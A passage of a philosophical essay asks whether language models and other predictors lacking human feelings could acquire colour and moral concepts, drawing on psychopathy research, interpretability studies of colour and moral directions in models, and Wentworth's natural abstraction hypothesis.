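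One blind participant explained an answer by saying that fairy-tale books are for children and that colours attract a child's attention. A sighted participant said that the fairy-tale books at home were colourful. GPT-4's explanation of its answer about instruction manuals included the words "Most I've seen", although it had only received text. A fluent explanation is therefore poor evidence that the speaker has had the experience it mentions, and this also applies to what people say about right and wrong.

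### Moral rules and psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality condition that involves dishonesty, poor impulse control, and a lack of empathy and guilt. If "wrong" is tied to horror or disapproval, psychopaths might be the moral counterpart of blind people.

A task that Elliot Turiel and his collaborators developed for children in the 1970s can be used to test this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, the experimenter describes a moral offence, such as one child hitting another, or a breach of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to school. The child says whether the act is wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the head teacher allowed it or if it happened at another school, and why. By the age of four, most children say that hitting would be wrong even if the head teacher allowed it, because it hurts someone, but that wearing pyjamas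 would be fine if the rules changed.

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a version of the task to people whom *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes as psychiatric hospital patients legally classified as having psychopathic disorder. They had difficulty distinguishing the two kinds of offence. Blair's explanation was that they lacked empathy, so they did not see a victim's suffering as a special reason against an act. On this account, a psychopath sees hurting someone as the same kind of offence as parking illegally.

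The details fit this explanation badly. If psychopaths see all rules as mere conventions, they should say that any act is acceptable once someone in authority allows it. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, notes that they tended instead to say that every offence would be wrong even if it were allowed. Blair thought they were trying to appear reformed in the hope of early release, but their answers could also mean that psychopaths treat all rules as moral ones. The sample was also small.

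In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy and tried to remove their incentive to look reformed. They told the prisoners that half the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules, so nobody could make a good impression by condemning everything. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners sorted the acts, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did. According to Levy, intelligence accounted for 54% of the variation in performance, and prisoners with higher scores on the emotional component did worse.

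Levy does not accept that these prisoners had intact moral knowledge. Blair had asked people whether an act was wrong, but Aharoni and his colleagues asked the prisoners which acts normal people would think wrong regardless of the rules. An anthropologist can answer such questions about a culture without sharing any of its morals. Aharoni and his colleagues also made the task easier by telling the prisoners how many acts belonged in each group.

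The strength of Levy's objection depends on the theory of value we accept. On the simplest dispositional theory, someone who can reliably tell which acts normal people would disapprove of knows which acts are wrong, just as a blind person who is told that a tomato looks red to others knows that it is red. But if wrong acts are those that merit disapproval, as McDowell held, a psychopath could predict what everyone would disapprove of without believing that any act merits disapproval. The colour studies don't reveal this gap because there is no difference between looking red to normal people and meriting a red look.

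### Small differences in judgement

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies of psychopathy and moral judgement, with 4,376 participants in total. The studies used two kinds of test. In one, people decided whether to sacrifice one person to save several others. In the other, based on Lawrence Kohlberg's work, they typically ranked reasons for and against an act, such as stealing a drug to save one's wife.

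The overall correlation between psychopathy and unusual answers was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for about 2% of the variation. The true correlation may be even lower, since the average was 0.18 in published studies but only 0.03 in unpublished ones. Most of the samples were of students or other members of the public, so the result is better evidence about mild psychopathic traits than about severe psychopathy.

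An unusual answer may not show a poor grasp of "wrong" either. In the sacrifice problems, the unusual answer is the utilitarian one, such as pushing a heavy man off a footbridge to stop a train that would kill five people. Many utilitarian philosophers would agree with it, and nobody concludes that they do not know what "wrong" means.

In a separate analysis, Marshall and colleagues looked at which considerations people call relevant to moral judgement. People with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to harm (a correlation of −0.26) and to fairness (−0.17), but the weight they gave to loyalty did not differ significantly. The correlation for harm was the strongest, as Blair's account would predict, but not significantly stronger than the others.

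Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, suggest why many studies found so little. Most had asked about physical harm, whereas the best-established deficit in psychopathy is in responding to other people's distress. Across three studies, they found that psychopathy impaired judgements about frightening people but had little effect on judgements about injuring them. Anyone can learn that broken bones are bad for people, much as blind people in the study of animals could infer that birds have feathers. It may be harder to judge how bad it is to frighten someone if other people's fear has little effect on you. But the participants may instead have understood how frightening an act was and thought that it didn't matter.

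### Knowing what is wrong and caring about it

Marshall and colleagues describe a 2010 study by Cima and colleagues, in which psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths understand right and wrong but do not care. If so, psychopaths can apply these concepts correctly without being moved by them.

Tassy and colleagues tested this distinction directly in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013). They gave 102 students dilemmas and asked them both whether an act was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits, especially emotional ones, were more likely to say they would sacrifice someone for a greater benefit, but no more likely to call the sacrifice acceptable. The choices were hypothetical and made by students rather than offenders, so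 they are only modest evidence about what psychopaths do.

More recent research suggests that the difference goes beyond motivation. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) describes a study that asked some people whether they themselves found an act acceptable, and others whether society would. People with different levels of psychopathy seemed to differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. In a 2021 study of offenders, *Rational, emotional, or both?*, total psychopathy scores had no meaningful link with moral decisions, but the separate components of psychopathy were linked to them in different ways, so a total score may hide effects that partly cancel out.

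Someone who knows that an act is wrong and doesn't care at all would be a problem for the link Michael Smith made between moral judgement and motivation. Smith could call such a person irrational, or deny that they really judge the act to be wrong. Levy takes the second option, but for a different reason. He compares psychopaths to the amoralist of older moral philosophy, who knows the moral rules but does not subscribe to them. He thinks psychopaths do not believe the moral judgements they voice about causing distress. He predicts that psychopaths would deny that some moral rules bind them if they were asked the right questions and had no reason to make a good impression. None of the experiments described here tested that prediction directly.

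The colour studies cannot settle this dispute, because believing that something is red doesn't commit anyone to caring about it. A blind person who says that tomatoes are red clearly believes it, and it isn't puzzling that they ignore colour when choosing tomatoes. Many philosophers think that believing an act is wrong does commit a person to caring, which is why an indifferent psychopath is puzzling.

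Psychopaths are also a less extreme case than people born blind. The Psychonomic Society's *We need to talk about Kevin (and psychopathy)* describes brain scans in which people with more of the emotional traits of psychopathy responded less to others' pain, though they still responded. Psychopaths also know from experience what it is like to be hurt. People with red-green colour blindness may be a closer comparison. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* reports that they link colours with emotions much as other people do. If psychopaths do well on moral tests, they may be relying partly on weak feelings of their own.

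Both groups also learned their words from people who have the responses. Kelli knew that grass was green and milk was white because sighted people had talked to her about colours. If nobody had ever seen colours, she would have had no one to learn the words from. No one has studied a community in which nobody feels sympathy. Members of such a community could still notice injuries and make rules against causing them, since a broken arm is easy to recognise.

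## Experiments on language models: sensory qualities and moral value

Like Kelli, language models learn the word "green" from people who can see, but they learn it through those people's writing. A model trained only on text has no senses. If it still treats colours, tastes and wrongs as similar or different as we do, the pattern of our responses must be recoverable from text.

### How to compare a model's colours with ours

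A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from what came before. It turns each piece into a long list of numbers and changes those numbers in a series of layers, about thirty in small models. Researchers can compare the numbers a layer produces for "red" with those for "orange". Representational alignment is the degree to which the items a model represents with similar numbers are the items people judge similar.

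In an invented example, one layer of model A represents red as (3, 1), orange as (2, 1) and blue as (0, 2). We can draw these as arrows from a common starting point. Researchers often measure the difference between two items as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 0 when the arrows point the same way. The table gives these differences for models A and B, next to people's ratings, from 0 to 10, of how different the colours look.

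| Pair | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 2 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Orange and blue | 8 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Red and blue | 9 | 0.68 | 0.40 |

Spearman's rank correlation, a common score, uses only the order of the pairs. Model A orders the three pairs as people do, so it scores 1. Model B puts blue closer to red than to orange, perhaps because articles about politics often mention red and blue together, and it scores 0.5. A model that reversed the human order would score −1. Three pairs are too few for a real test, but 122 colours make 7,381 pairs.

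The score depends on how the colours are related, not on how any of them looks. If everyone's experiences of red and green were swapped in a way that preserved all the similarities, people would give the same ratings and every model's score would stay the same. A high alignment score is therefore no evidence that a model has colour experiences.

### Colour, pitch and taste

The first results were encouraging. Abdou and colleagues reported in 2021 that text-only models arrange colour words in a way that partly matches how people arrange colours. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked models directly for sensory judgements and got human-like answers.

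More recent studies look inside the models, layer by layer. Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, examined four open models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts). Short prompts named a colour by its web code, a musical tone by its frequency, a taste by a substance such as quinine, or a feeling such as being afraid. The human data for colour, pitch and taste came from earlier experiments on which stimuli people judge similar or confuse, and the data for emotion came from people's ratings of words on pleasantness, arousal and dominance.

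The early layers showed little order. In the middle layers, the colours formed a ring like the colour wheel, the tones formed an arc, and the emotions spread out by pleasantness and arousal. The overall map of tastes also resembled the human one, though individual pairs of tastes matched less well. This structure weakened in later layers, closer to the next-word prediction, but lasted longest for the emotions.

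The result for emotion is less surprising than it looks, because the human data were ratings of words. The colour codes also made the task much easier for the models. In the code #9B081A, the three pairs of characters give the amounts of red, green and blue light, in that order. When Singh and Chopra had models complete the prompt for this colour, one description was "60% red, 3% green, 10% blue", which only restates the code as percentages. Engineers specify colours by three lights because human eyes have three types of cone, so the codes contain some information about our eyes.

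In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) used people's descriptions of colours instead of codes. About 8,500 were plain descriptions in ten languages, such as "dark green", and about 21,000 were more inventive ones in six, such as "garden's darkest night". They tested six open models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters, one of which had also learned from images. Their standard was CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. They also used a different score, which runs from 0 for no match between two patterns of similarity to 1 for a perfect match.

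Alignment with CIELAB was weak, between 0.0 and 0.2. With the descriptions, it was highest in the first few layers and had fallen by about 80% by the last. When Loyola and colleagues compared a model's arrangement of the same colours in two languages, alignment was higher, between 0.15 and 0.7. They conclude that models learn a geometry of colour language that is partly universal, but not the geometry of colour perception.

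These findings are compatible with Singh and Chopra's. In both studies, alignment is strongest well before the last layer and then fades. The scores are on different scales, so they cannot be compared directly. The inputs also differ, which should affect the scores. A code specifies a colour exactly, but even someone with perfect eyesight could not place a description such as "garden's darkest night" precisely on a colour chart. Loyola and colleagues' results support this explanation. In one model with 9 billion parameters, plain English descriptions that contained a basic colour word, such as "bright red", reached an alignment of 0.40, while those without one, such as "dull teal", reached only 0.10.

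Models can have considerable information about colour even when alignment is weak. Loyola and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal numbers of Mistral-7B, and it distinguished warm from cool colours with 96.7% accuracy.

The contrast between language and perception is harder to accept. Agreement across languages is an easier test because it compares a model with itself rather than with an outside standard. Speakers of all ten languages also have the same kind of eyes, so what their colour words have in common may come from human vision. But language does make some difference of its own. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 sorted the same colour codes into different categories in Russian and English.

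A model's alignment also depends on its prompt. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave text-only models with up to 32 billion parameters captions of pictures or sounds to continue. When a model was prompted to imagine seeing the scene, the similarities among its internal representations moved closer to those of a model trained only on images. Prompting it to imagine hearing the scene moved them closer to those of a model trained on sounds. Larger models showed higher alignment. Adding random visual words to a caption lowered alignment, so visual vocabulary alone does not explain the gain. The study compared models with other models, not with people, but its results suggest that a single measurement of a model's layers can underestimate what the model has learned about the senses.

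### What colour is "gricker"?

Researchers can also compare a model's answers with people's. *Statistical or Embodied?*, the 2025 study of colour metaphors by Ethan Nadler, Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues, used words with no standard colour, including invented words and the names of emotions and school subjects. More than 500 men with normal colour vision and more than 150 colour-blind men chose the best match for each word from a dozen colours. The researchers put each question to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, more than 100 times.

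For any given word, 20% to 40% of people in each group chose the same colour, compared with the 8% expected by chance. Colour-blind and colour-seeing men agreed with each other more than either group agreed with GPT-3.5, although the model's own answers were consistent. According to Stanford's *Does AI interpret colors like we do?*, both people and the model linked "math" with blue, but people most often chose grey for the invented word "gricker", while the model overwhelmingly chose green. When asked for the opposite of the colour of "math", people most often chose pink and the model chose purple. The model also had trouble with new metaphors, such as "the meeting made him burgundy", an example given by USC Chan.

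The researchers also tested painters, who were the most likely to explain new metaphors by referring to the experience of colour. The Cognitive Science Society's *Color Metaphors, Language Models, and Embodied Minds* concludes that associations in language may account for much of what colour words mean, but that working with colour enriches their meaning. The comparison with colour-blind men does not show how much of this meaning depends on seeing colour, because most colour-blind people see many colours. People blind from birth would be a better test.

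GPT-3.5 was also a weak model by later standards, and GPT-4 did better on a similar task. In *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4's ratings with those of American students for all 4,970 pairings of 71 colours with 70 concepts. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the average human rating at 0.71 when colours were given as codes and at 0.76 when they were given as images of colour patches. Ratings from two halves of the human group correlated at 0.93, so GPT-4 had learned most but not all of the pattern.

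The concepts included evil, greed, justice, love and peace. GPT-4's answers were close to people's for "love" but not for "greed". How well GPT-4 did depended less on how abstract a concept was than on how strongly people link it with particular colours. It did worse on concepts with weak links, and people also agree less with one another about those concepts.

Mukherjee and colleagues also suggest that a model could learn exact colours from text, because web pages contain the codes that tell a browser which colours to display. For example, a designer who gives a page about strawberries a red border writes the code for that red near the word "strawberry". These codes record which colours looked right to someone who could see them.

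Training on images does not by itself make models match colours to words as people do. In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) tested 162 models trained on captioned images, using the 480 colours of a board game in which players match colours to words. The models' choices were close to those of 316 people for words such as the names of foods and plants, but not for abstract or subjective words, for which the models often chose the same blue.

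### Smells, movements and feelings

Colour is only one of the qualities that Locke discussed. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 words. Some questions were about the senses, such as how much we experience a flower by smelling it. Others were about movement, such as how much we experience it by moving the torso. The rest, such as how pleasant or arousing a word is, did not mention a particular sense or part of the body.

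Xu and colleagues counted a model as human-like on a question if they found no evidence that it agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of questions on which each model met this standard.

| Model | Neither sense nor movement (7 questions) | Senses (6) | Movement (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
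| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Models that had learned from images as well as text, such as GPT-4 and Gemini, were closer to people on questions related to vision. Xu and colleagues also compared whole patterns of similarity, because pasta and roses may both have a strong smell although pasta is much more like noodles. The models again did best in areas other than the senses and movement. The gap may not be permanent. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a later study that improved models' ratings by training them further on some of the human ratings, though this method depends on giving the models more human responses.

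Human writing therefore seems to convey how pleasant or exciting things are better than how they smell or how we handle them. That is promising for value words if those words depend on feelings. But rating a feeling when asked is different from mentioning it unprompted. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested both in 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These three were leading models in early 2026, though their makers have since released stronger ones.

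In the main experiment, each model listed four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. Another model, which Chlapanis and colleagues had checked against human coders, sorted the answers into sensory and bodily experience, emotions and other inner states, social content, and mere verbal association. The researchers then tested whether the words that brought emotions to mind for people also did so for the models, and did the same for the other categories. They estimated that two groups of people would correlate with each other at about 0.97. The best model's correlation with people was 0.38, GPT-5.4's was 0.30, and Claude Opus 4.6's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's were each about 0.26.

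All the models gave too many verbal associations and too few emotions. They resembled one another more than they resembled people, and larger models did not do reliably better. The human answers came from a study of German words, which might have lowered the models' scores, but a second experiment with different words and categories gave almost the same result. When Chlapanis and colleagues instead asked models to rate nouns directly on qualities of this kind, the best model's correlation with human ratings was only about 0.1 below the human level, and larger models did better.

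So a model can have information about which words people connect with feelings and still not use it as people do, like someone who knows that funerals are sad but mentions only coffins and black clothes when asked about them. This gap is more serious for value concepts than the one about smells, because McDowell thought that people already draw on their feelings when they recognise cruelty, without being asked about them.

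### Moral directions

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for moral distinctions inside 14 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They used about 200 short scenarios for each concern, plus a similar set about breaches of social convention. Turiel's task tests the same contrast between moral and conventional breaches in children.

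The researchers found a direction for care by averaging a layer's numbers over the care scenarios and subtracting the average over contrasting scenarios. This direction points from the contrasting scenarios towards the care scenarios. They then took Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern and measured how far along the direction each post lay. The models received only the text of the posts, not the labels.

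Seven of the models had been trained only to predict text, and the other seven were versions of the same models trained further to follow instructions. In all seven text predictors, the directions separated the labelled posts from the comparison posts for all five concerns, so the directions existed before the models were trained to give acceptable answers. Further training strengthened some directions and weakened others. Care became much more distinct in one Llama model, while all five concerns became less distinct in one Qwen model.

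The separation was often modest. Across all 35 cases, the minimum Yu and colleagues report is that a labelled post would rank above a comparison post just over 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. It is also hard to accept their suggestion that the result supports the theory that morality has several distinct foundations, because they started with five sets of scenarios, and texts about five different subjects will usually produce five different directions.

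To test whether the directions affect what models do, Yu and colleagues added each one to a model's internal numbers while the model answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers shifted steadily with the amount added. Adding more of the care direction, for example, made the model give care more weight, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the model's answers depend on something close to the directions the researchers found.

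It is less clear what the care direction represents. Yu and colleagues broke some of the directions down into simpler features, which for care included physical suffering and emotional distress. Both describe the victim, not anyone's disapproval. If Pettit is right that our responses can lead us to a feature that does not depend on them, a model might learn the feature from our writing and represent it without representing the response. The experiment does not separate the feature from the response, because people condemn most of the posts that describe suffering.

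### Different kinds of good

People also distinguish a good deed from a good sentence or a good watch. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models make the same distinction. They wrote 17 sentences about acts ranging from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People rated the 68 sentences for morality and grammar, and the two sets of ratings were almost unrelated (correlation 0.05).

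In a second set of 68 sentences, the same acts took place near an object such as a cheap or expensive watch. Here Cho and colleagues compared models' ratings of economic value with the object's retail price. This table gives the correlations for five of the models:

| Model | Grammar ratings and human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings and human moral ratings | Economic ratings and price | Economic ratings and human moral ratings |
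|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

Several open models rated sentences about immoral acts as less grammatical. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen 2.5 7B gave −3.77 for grammar to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages. Closed models, whose weights are not public, did not make this mistake. Grammatical errors barely affected any model's moral ratings, which correlated with human ratings at 0.91 or more.

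The economic results are harder to interpret. The models rated the economic value of a whole sentence, so a model might reasonably have rated the act rather than the watch. Cho and colleagues also took the correct answers from shop prices rather than from people, so we don't know whether human ratings would have been free of moral influence.

Intervening inside the models gave clearer evidence of interference. Cho and colleagues found a moral direction much as Yu and colleagues had, and reversed it while the model produced its ratings. In Qwen 2.5 7B, this raised the correlation between economic ratings and price from 0.20 to 0.55 and also improved the grammar ratings. Removing the direction had not worked reliably, and the researchers do not know why.

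The number of parameters did not predict which models mixed up the kinds of value, and the overlap was present before the models were trained to follow instructions. Cho and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from the word "good", which people use for deeds, meals and sentences. If so, these models have partly learned a single scale from good to bad. That would be a poor basis for a theory like D'Arms and Jacobson's, on which funny, shameful and fearsome things merit different feelings. Rating a sentence as less grammatical because it describes a cruel act also closely resembles the moralistic fallacy that D'Arms and Jacobson warn against in judging jokes.

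### From recovering a response to being guided by it

Together, these experiments are good evidence that much of the pattern of human responses can be recovered from text. GPT-4's agreement with blind and sighted people about the colours of manufactured objects supports the same conclusion. But all the language models had learned from people who see colours and condemn cruelty, so the experiments cannot show that a system without human data would form the same groupings.

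The closest thing to such a test involves models that learn from images without words. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) compared 11 image models with 86 overlapping colour categories based on a survey of 2,496 people. The models that best matched the human categories had learned only to fill in missing parts of pictures. Their alignment was about 0.67, while models trained in other ways, including on captions or labelled images, reached at most 0.58. The models trained to fill in pictures remained ahead after Igali and Shamoi removed the part of the match that ordinary colour distance could explain.

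A learner can therefore come close to human colour categories without using human words, but this one still relied on photographs made for human eyes. A digital photograph normally records only three values at each point, because that is enough for human vision, and it discards most of the differences between metamers. A model trained on such photographs therefore receives data already filtered roughly as our cones filter light. It is hard to think of a way to learn about value with even this much independence from human responses, because a camera can record an injury but can record horror only by filming someone who is horrified. None of these experiments tests whether a learner would arrive at our value concepts anyway because they are useful for prediction.

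The experiments provide little evidence about whether a model's moral distinctions guide what it does. A model that predicts text has to continue a villain's speech as well as a nurse's, and it needs to distinguish cruelty from kindness for both. Adding the care direction changed answers to a questionnaire, but answering a questionnaire is different from making a decision with consequences, and Cho and colleagues leave the link between a model's representation of value and its choices to future work. Levy raised a similar doubt about the prisoners who could pick out the acts that normal people think wrong. The evidence from inside models also comes from open models with at most about 70 billion parameters. For closed models, researchers had to rely mainly on the models' answers.

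Almost all the tests of colour and value also used human answers as the standard, usually an average over many people. That standard suits colour better than value if McDowell is right that cruel acts merit horror. If researchers had collected moral ratings in a society that approved of slavery, a model would have earned a perfect score by approving of it too. To test for a concept of merit, researchers would have to check whether a model can recognise when most people's response is mistaken and give reasons that those people could come to accept.

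## Would a predictor without human feelings keep value concepts?

Language models learn the pattern of our responses from the writing of people who have those responses. A different system, such as another kind of AI or an intelligent alien, might have no human feelings and no interest in our welfare, and form whatever concepts help it predict what it observes. There is a good case that such a system would find the concept of wrongness useful if the things it had to predict included people.

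### What one variable saves

The acts that people condemn have little in common physically. A lie is a series of sounds, a theft moves an object, and pollution changes the chemistry of a river. Someone who described these events only as particles and forces would find no obvious feature that distinguishes them from a true remark, a purchase and a rainstorm. But people react to the condemned acts in similar ways. Witnesses complain, friends stop calling, and courts impose fines. A predictor could learn separately how each person reacts to each kind of act, but it would learn faster if it detected that these reactions occur together.

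A value concept could reduce how much a predictor has to learn. Suppose eight people hear about an act, and each either condemns it or doesn't. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations of reactions. A predictor that treats each combination separately has to learn 255 probabilities, since all 256 add up to 1 and the last follows from the rest.

Suppose the reactions depend on a hidden feature called "wrong", which half of all acts have. Each person condemns an act with probability 0.9 if it is wrong and 0.1 if it isn't, and the reactions are otherwise independent. The predictor then needs one number for how common wrong acts are and two for each of the eight people, or 1 + (8 × 2) = 17 numbers.

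The variable also lets the predictor use some people's judgments to predict another person's. If an act is wrong, the chance that the first three people all condemn it is 0.9³ = 0.729. If it isn't wrong, the chance is 0.1³ = 0.001. After three condemnations, the probability that the act is wrong is therefore 0.729 ÷ 0.730, or about 0.999, and the probability that a fourth person will condemn it is about 0.90.

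| Condemnations so far | Probability that the act is wrong | Probability that the next person condemns it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.90 |

The saving grows with the number of people. For 20 people, the full table needs more than a million numbers and the hidden variable needs 41. The predictor can use this variable without feeling disapproval or having the word "wrong".

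Without people, a variable for wrongness would not help the system predict anything, because there would be no human reactions to predict. The system might still keep track of broken bones and polluted rivers, which affect other things, but it would have no reason to group lies with oil spills. It would still have a use for temperature, since a hot rock melts snow whether or not anybody is there. Wrongness is like colour in this way, since a system that never had to predict creatures with eyes like ours would gain nothing by grouping metamers, which are physically different lights that look the same to us.

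### Wentworth's hypothesis

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has a more general theory of why different minds might form the same concepts. In a 2020 essay, *Alignment By Default*, he describes an abstraction as a summary of the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. The exact positions of the molecules in a tree have no predictable effect at a distance, because the random motion of the air wipes out their influence. A system with limited computing power therefore benefits from discarding this information and keeping the summary "tree". A natural abstraction is a summary that many different learning systems would arrive at because it helps prediction, and the natural abstraction hypothesis is that many of our ordinary concepts are natural abstractions. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 critique, separates the claim that learners converge from Wentworth's mathematical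 account of what they converge on.

The current version of the mathematics comes from Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some data but may explain the data with different hidden variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers. Her variable has to meet two conditions:

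- **Mediation:** once we know the variable, the separate parts of the data give no further information about one another.
- **Redundancy:** each part of the data is enough by itself to determine the variable.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions. We can measure it in any large enough region of the gas, and once we know it, knowing the details of one region doesn't help us predict the details of a distant one.

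The proof assumes that Bob's variable also satisfies mediation, so any information that two parts of the data share has to pass through it. Redundancy means that both parts contain the value of Alice's variable, so Bob's variable must contain it too. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other kind of variable gives Alice this guarantee, since Bob could always choose one part of the data as his own hidden variable.

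In the invented example, "wrong" satisfies mediation by design. It doesn't satisfy redundancy if each part of the data is a single reaction, because one person's reaction matches the hidden feature only 90% of the time. But if we divide the eight people into two groups of four and settle ties by a coin toss, the majority in either group matches the feature about 97% of the time. With much larger groups, the majority would almost always match it. The theorem holds approximately when its conditions do, so another system that predicted these people equally well, and could explain why the two groups agree, would have nearly all the information in our variable. That information might not be in a convenient form, though. Bob's variable could be a huge record, and he might need a long time to work out from it whether an act was wrong.

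The example also assumes that a single feature lies behind everyone's reactions, and Wentworth doubts that this is true of real values. In 2020 he gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple representation of human values. He has since explained that he is confident that the things people value are natural abstractions. People care about trees, cars and other people, not quantum fields or random sets of atoms. He is much less confident that "human values" themselves are a natural abstraction, because values differ between cultures far more than ideas of what counts as a tree.

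Suppose four of the eight people in the example belong to a community that condemns different acts. One variable will no longer explain all the reactions, but the predictor could use two, one for each community. It would need 19 numbers, three for how often acts are wrong by one standard, the other or both, and 16 for the eight people. That is still far fewer than 255, but the predictor now has two concepts of wrongness, each relative to one community's standard, instead of a single concept that covers both. The surveys suggest that real people fall between these cases, since nearly everyone condemns robbery but people are divided about abortion.

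The same problem arises for colour at the edges of categories. *Convergence of abstractions*, a research group's summary of its interests, notes that people share abstractions such as "cat" and "pain" but disagree about whether a particular colour is blue or green, and about how "freedom" applies to a particular case. A good predictor would learn where each speaker draws the line. Speakers draw the line between blue and green in similar places, but their lines for freedom may be so far apart that it is unclear whether they share a concept.

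### Whether the world or the learners explain the agreement

Some critics think Wentworth overstates how much the world determines which abstractions a system forms. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when systems share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the systems are similar. If two systems are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white camera, the first might form a concept of blue while the second does not. Wentworth replied that different senses make convergence harder but do not prevent it. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, but we found both concepts useful as our abilities grew.

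The essay's other example concerns goals. A player moves a cursor around a six-by-six grid and can turn each square black or white. Player A scores a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. A short program for playing well would use the categories "top half" and "bottom half". Player B scores points for white squares around the outer rim and black squares in the middle, so B's program would use "rim" and "middle" instead. Both players observe the grid in the same way, but they divide it up differently because they have different goals.

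A reader responded by putting both players on the same board. They now want different colours on 18 of the 36 squares, and B will keep changing some of the squares A has just changed. A can predict which ones only by learning the categories "rim" and "middle", though they are useless for A's own goal. *The AI is the model* similarly argues that an AI predicting a particular person needs a concept of the gym, because the gym features in that person's plans and desires.

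The two-player game supports the argument that a predictor would keep value concepts, but it also supports much of what the critic said. A learns B's categories because B has them, not because the grid divides into a rim and a middle. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, compares shared concepts to the similar shapes of sharks and dolphins. Both animals had to move quickly through water, but they also shared a backbone, and squid solved the same problem with a very different body. The essay predicts that aliens who landed here would already understand arithmetic and solid objects, and would acquire concepts such as money, smiles and promises if they studied us. *An Ontology of Representations* argues that current AI systems are converging on "the human-scale world as filtered through human instruments and theories". If so, the similarity between models' concepts and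 ours is weak evidence about what a very different learner would do.

Another objection is that human values stand out in data about modern people but not in data about the universe at large. A system that studied only stars and gases would never come across them, and one that studied animals or medieval villages would learn different values. This is correct, and it rules out the claim that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover our values by studying nature. It doesn't affect the claim that a system would need these concepts to predict us. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives the similar example of a chess pawn. Nobody would group a carved piece of wood with a shape on a screen unless they were thinking about chess, but anyone who wants to predict chess players has to group them.

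Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thinks advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, raised a related doubt in the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. In that 2024 essay, Wentworth put the chance that Yudkowsky is right about alien concepts at 10–20%. Yudkowsky would not be surprised if an AI had thoughts about electrons, but he expects much less overlap for concepts whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own make-up, such as "easy to understand" and human values. He thinks most people do not notice this dependence because they project the boundary onto the environment. His view is close to what Hume said about vice, and to what philosophers mean by a response-dependent concept.

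If value concepts are response-dependent, Yudkowsky is right that an AI could not find their boundaries by examining its own workings or the acts alone. But another participant in the discussion replied that what people do also depends on their make-up, so a system that predicts people efficiently would have to represent their values somewhere. In the same way, it would have to represent the sensitivities of their cones to predict which lights they cannot tell apart. This reply seems to show that the predictor would have a concept of what people find wrong, but not that it would apply the concept to anything except people's behaviour.

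### Replacing the concept with something finer

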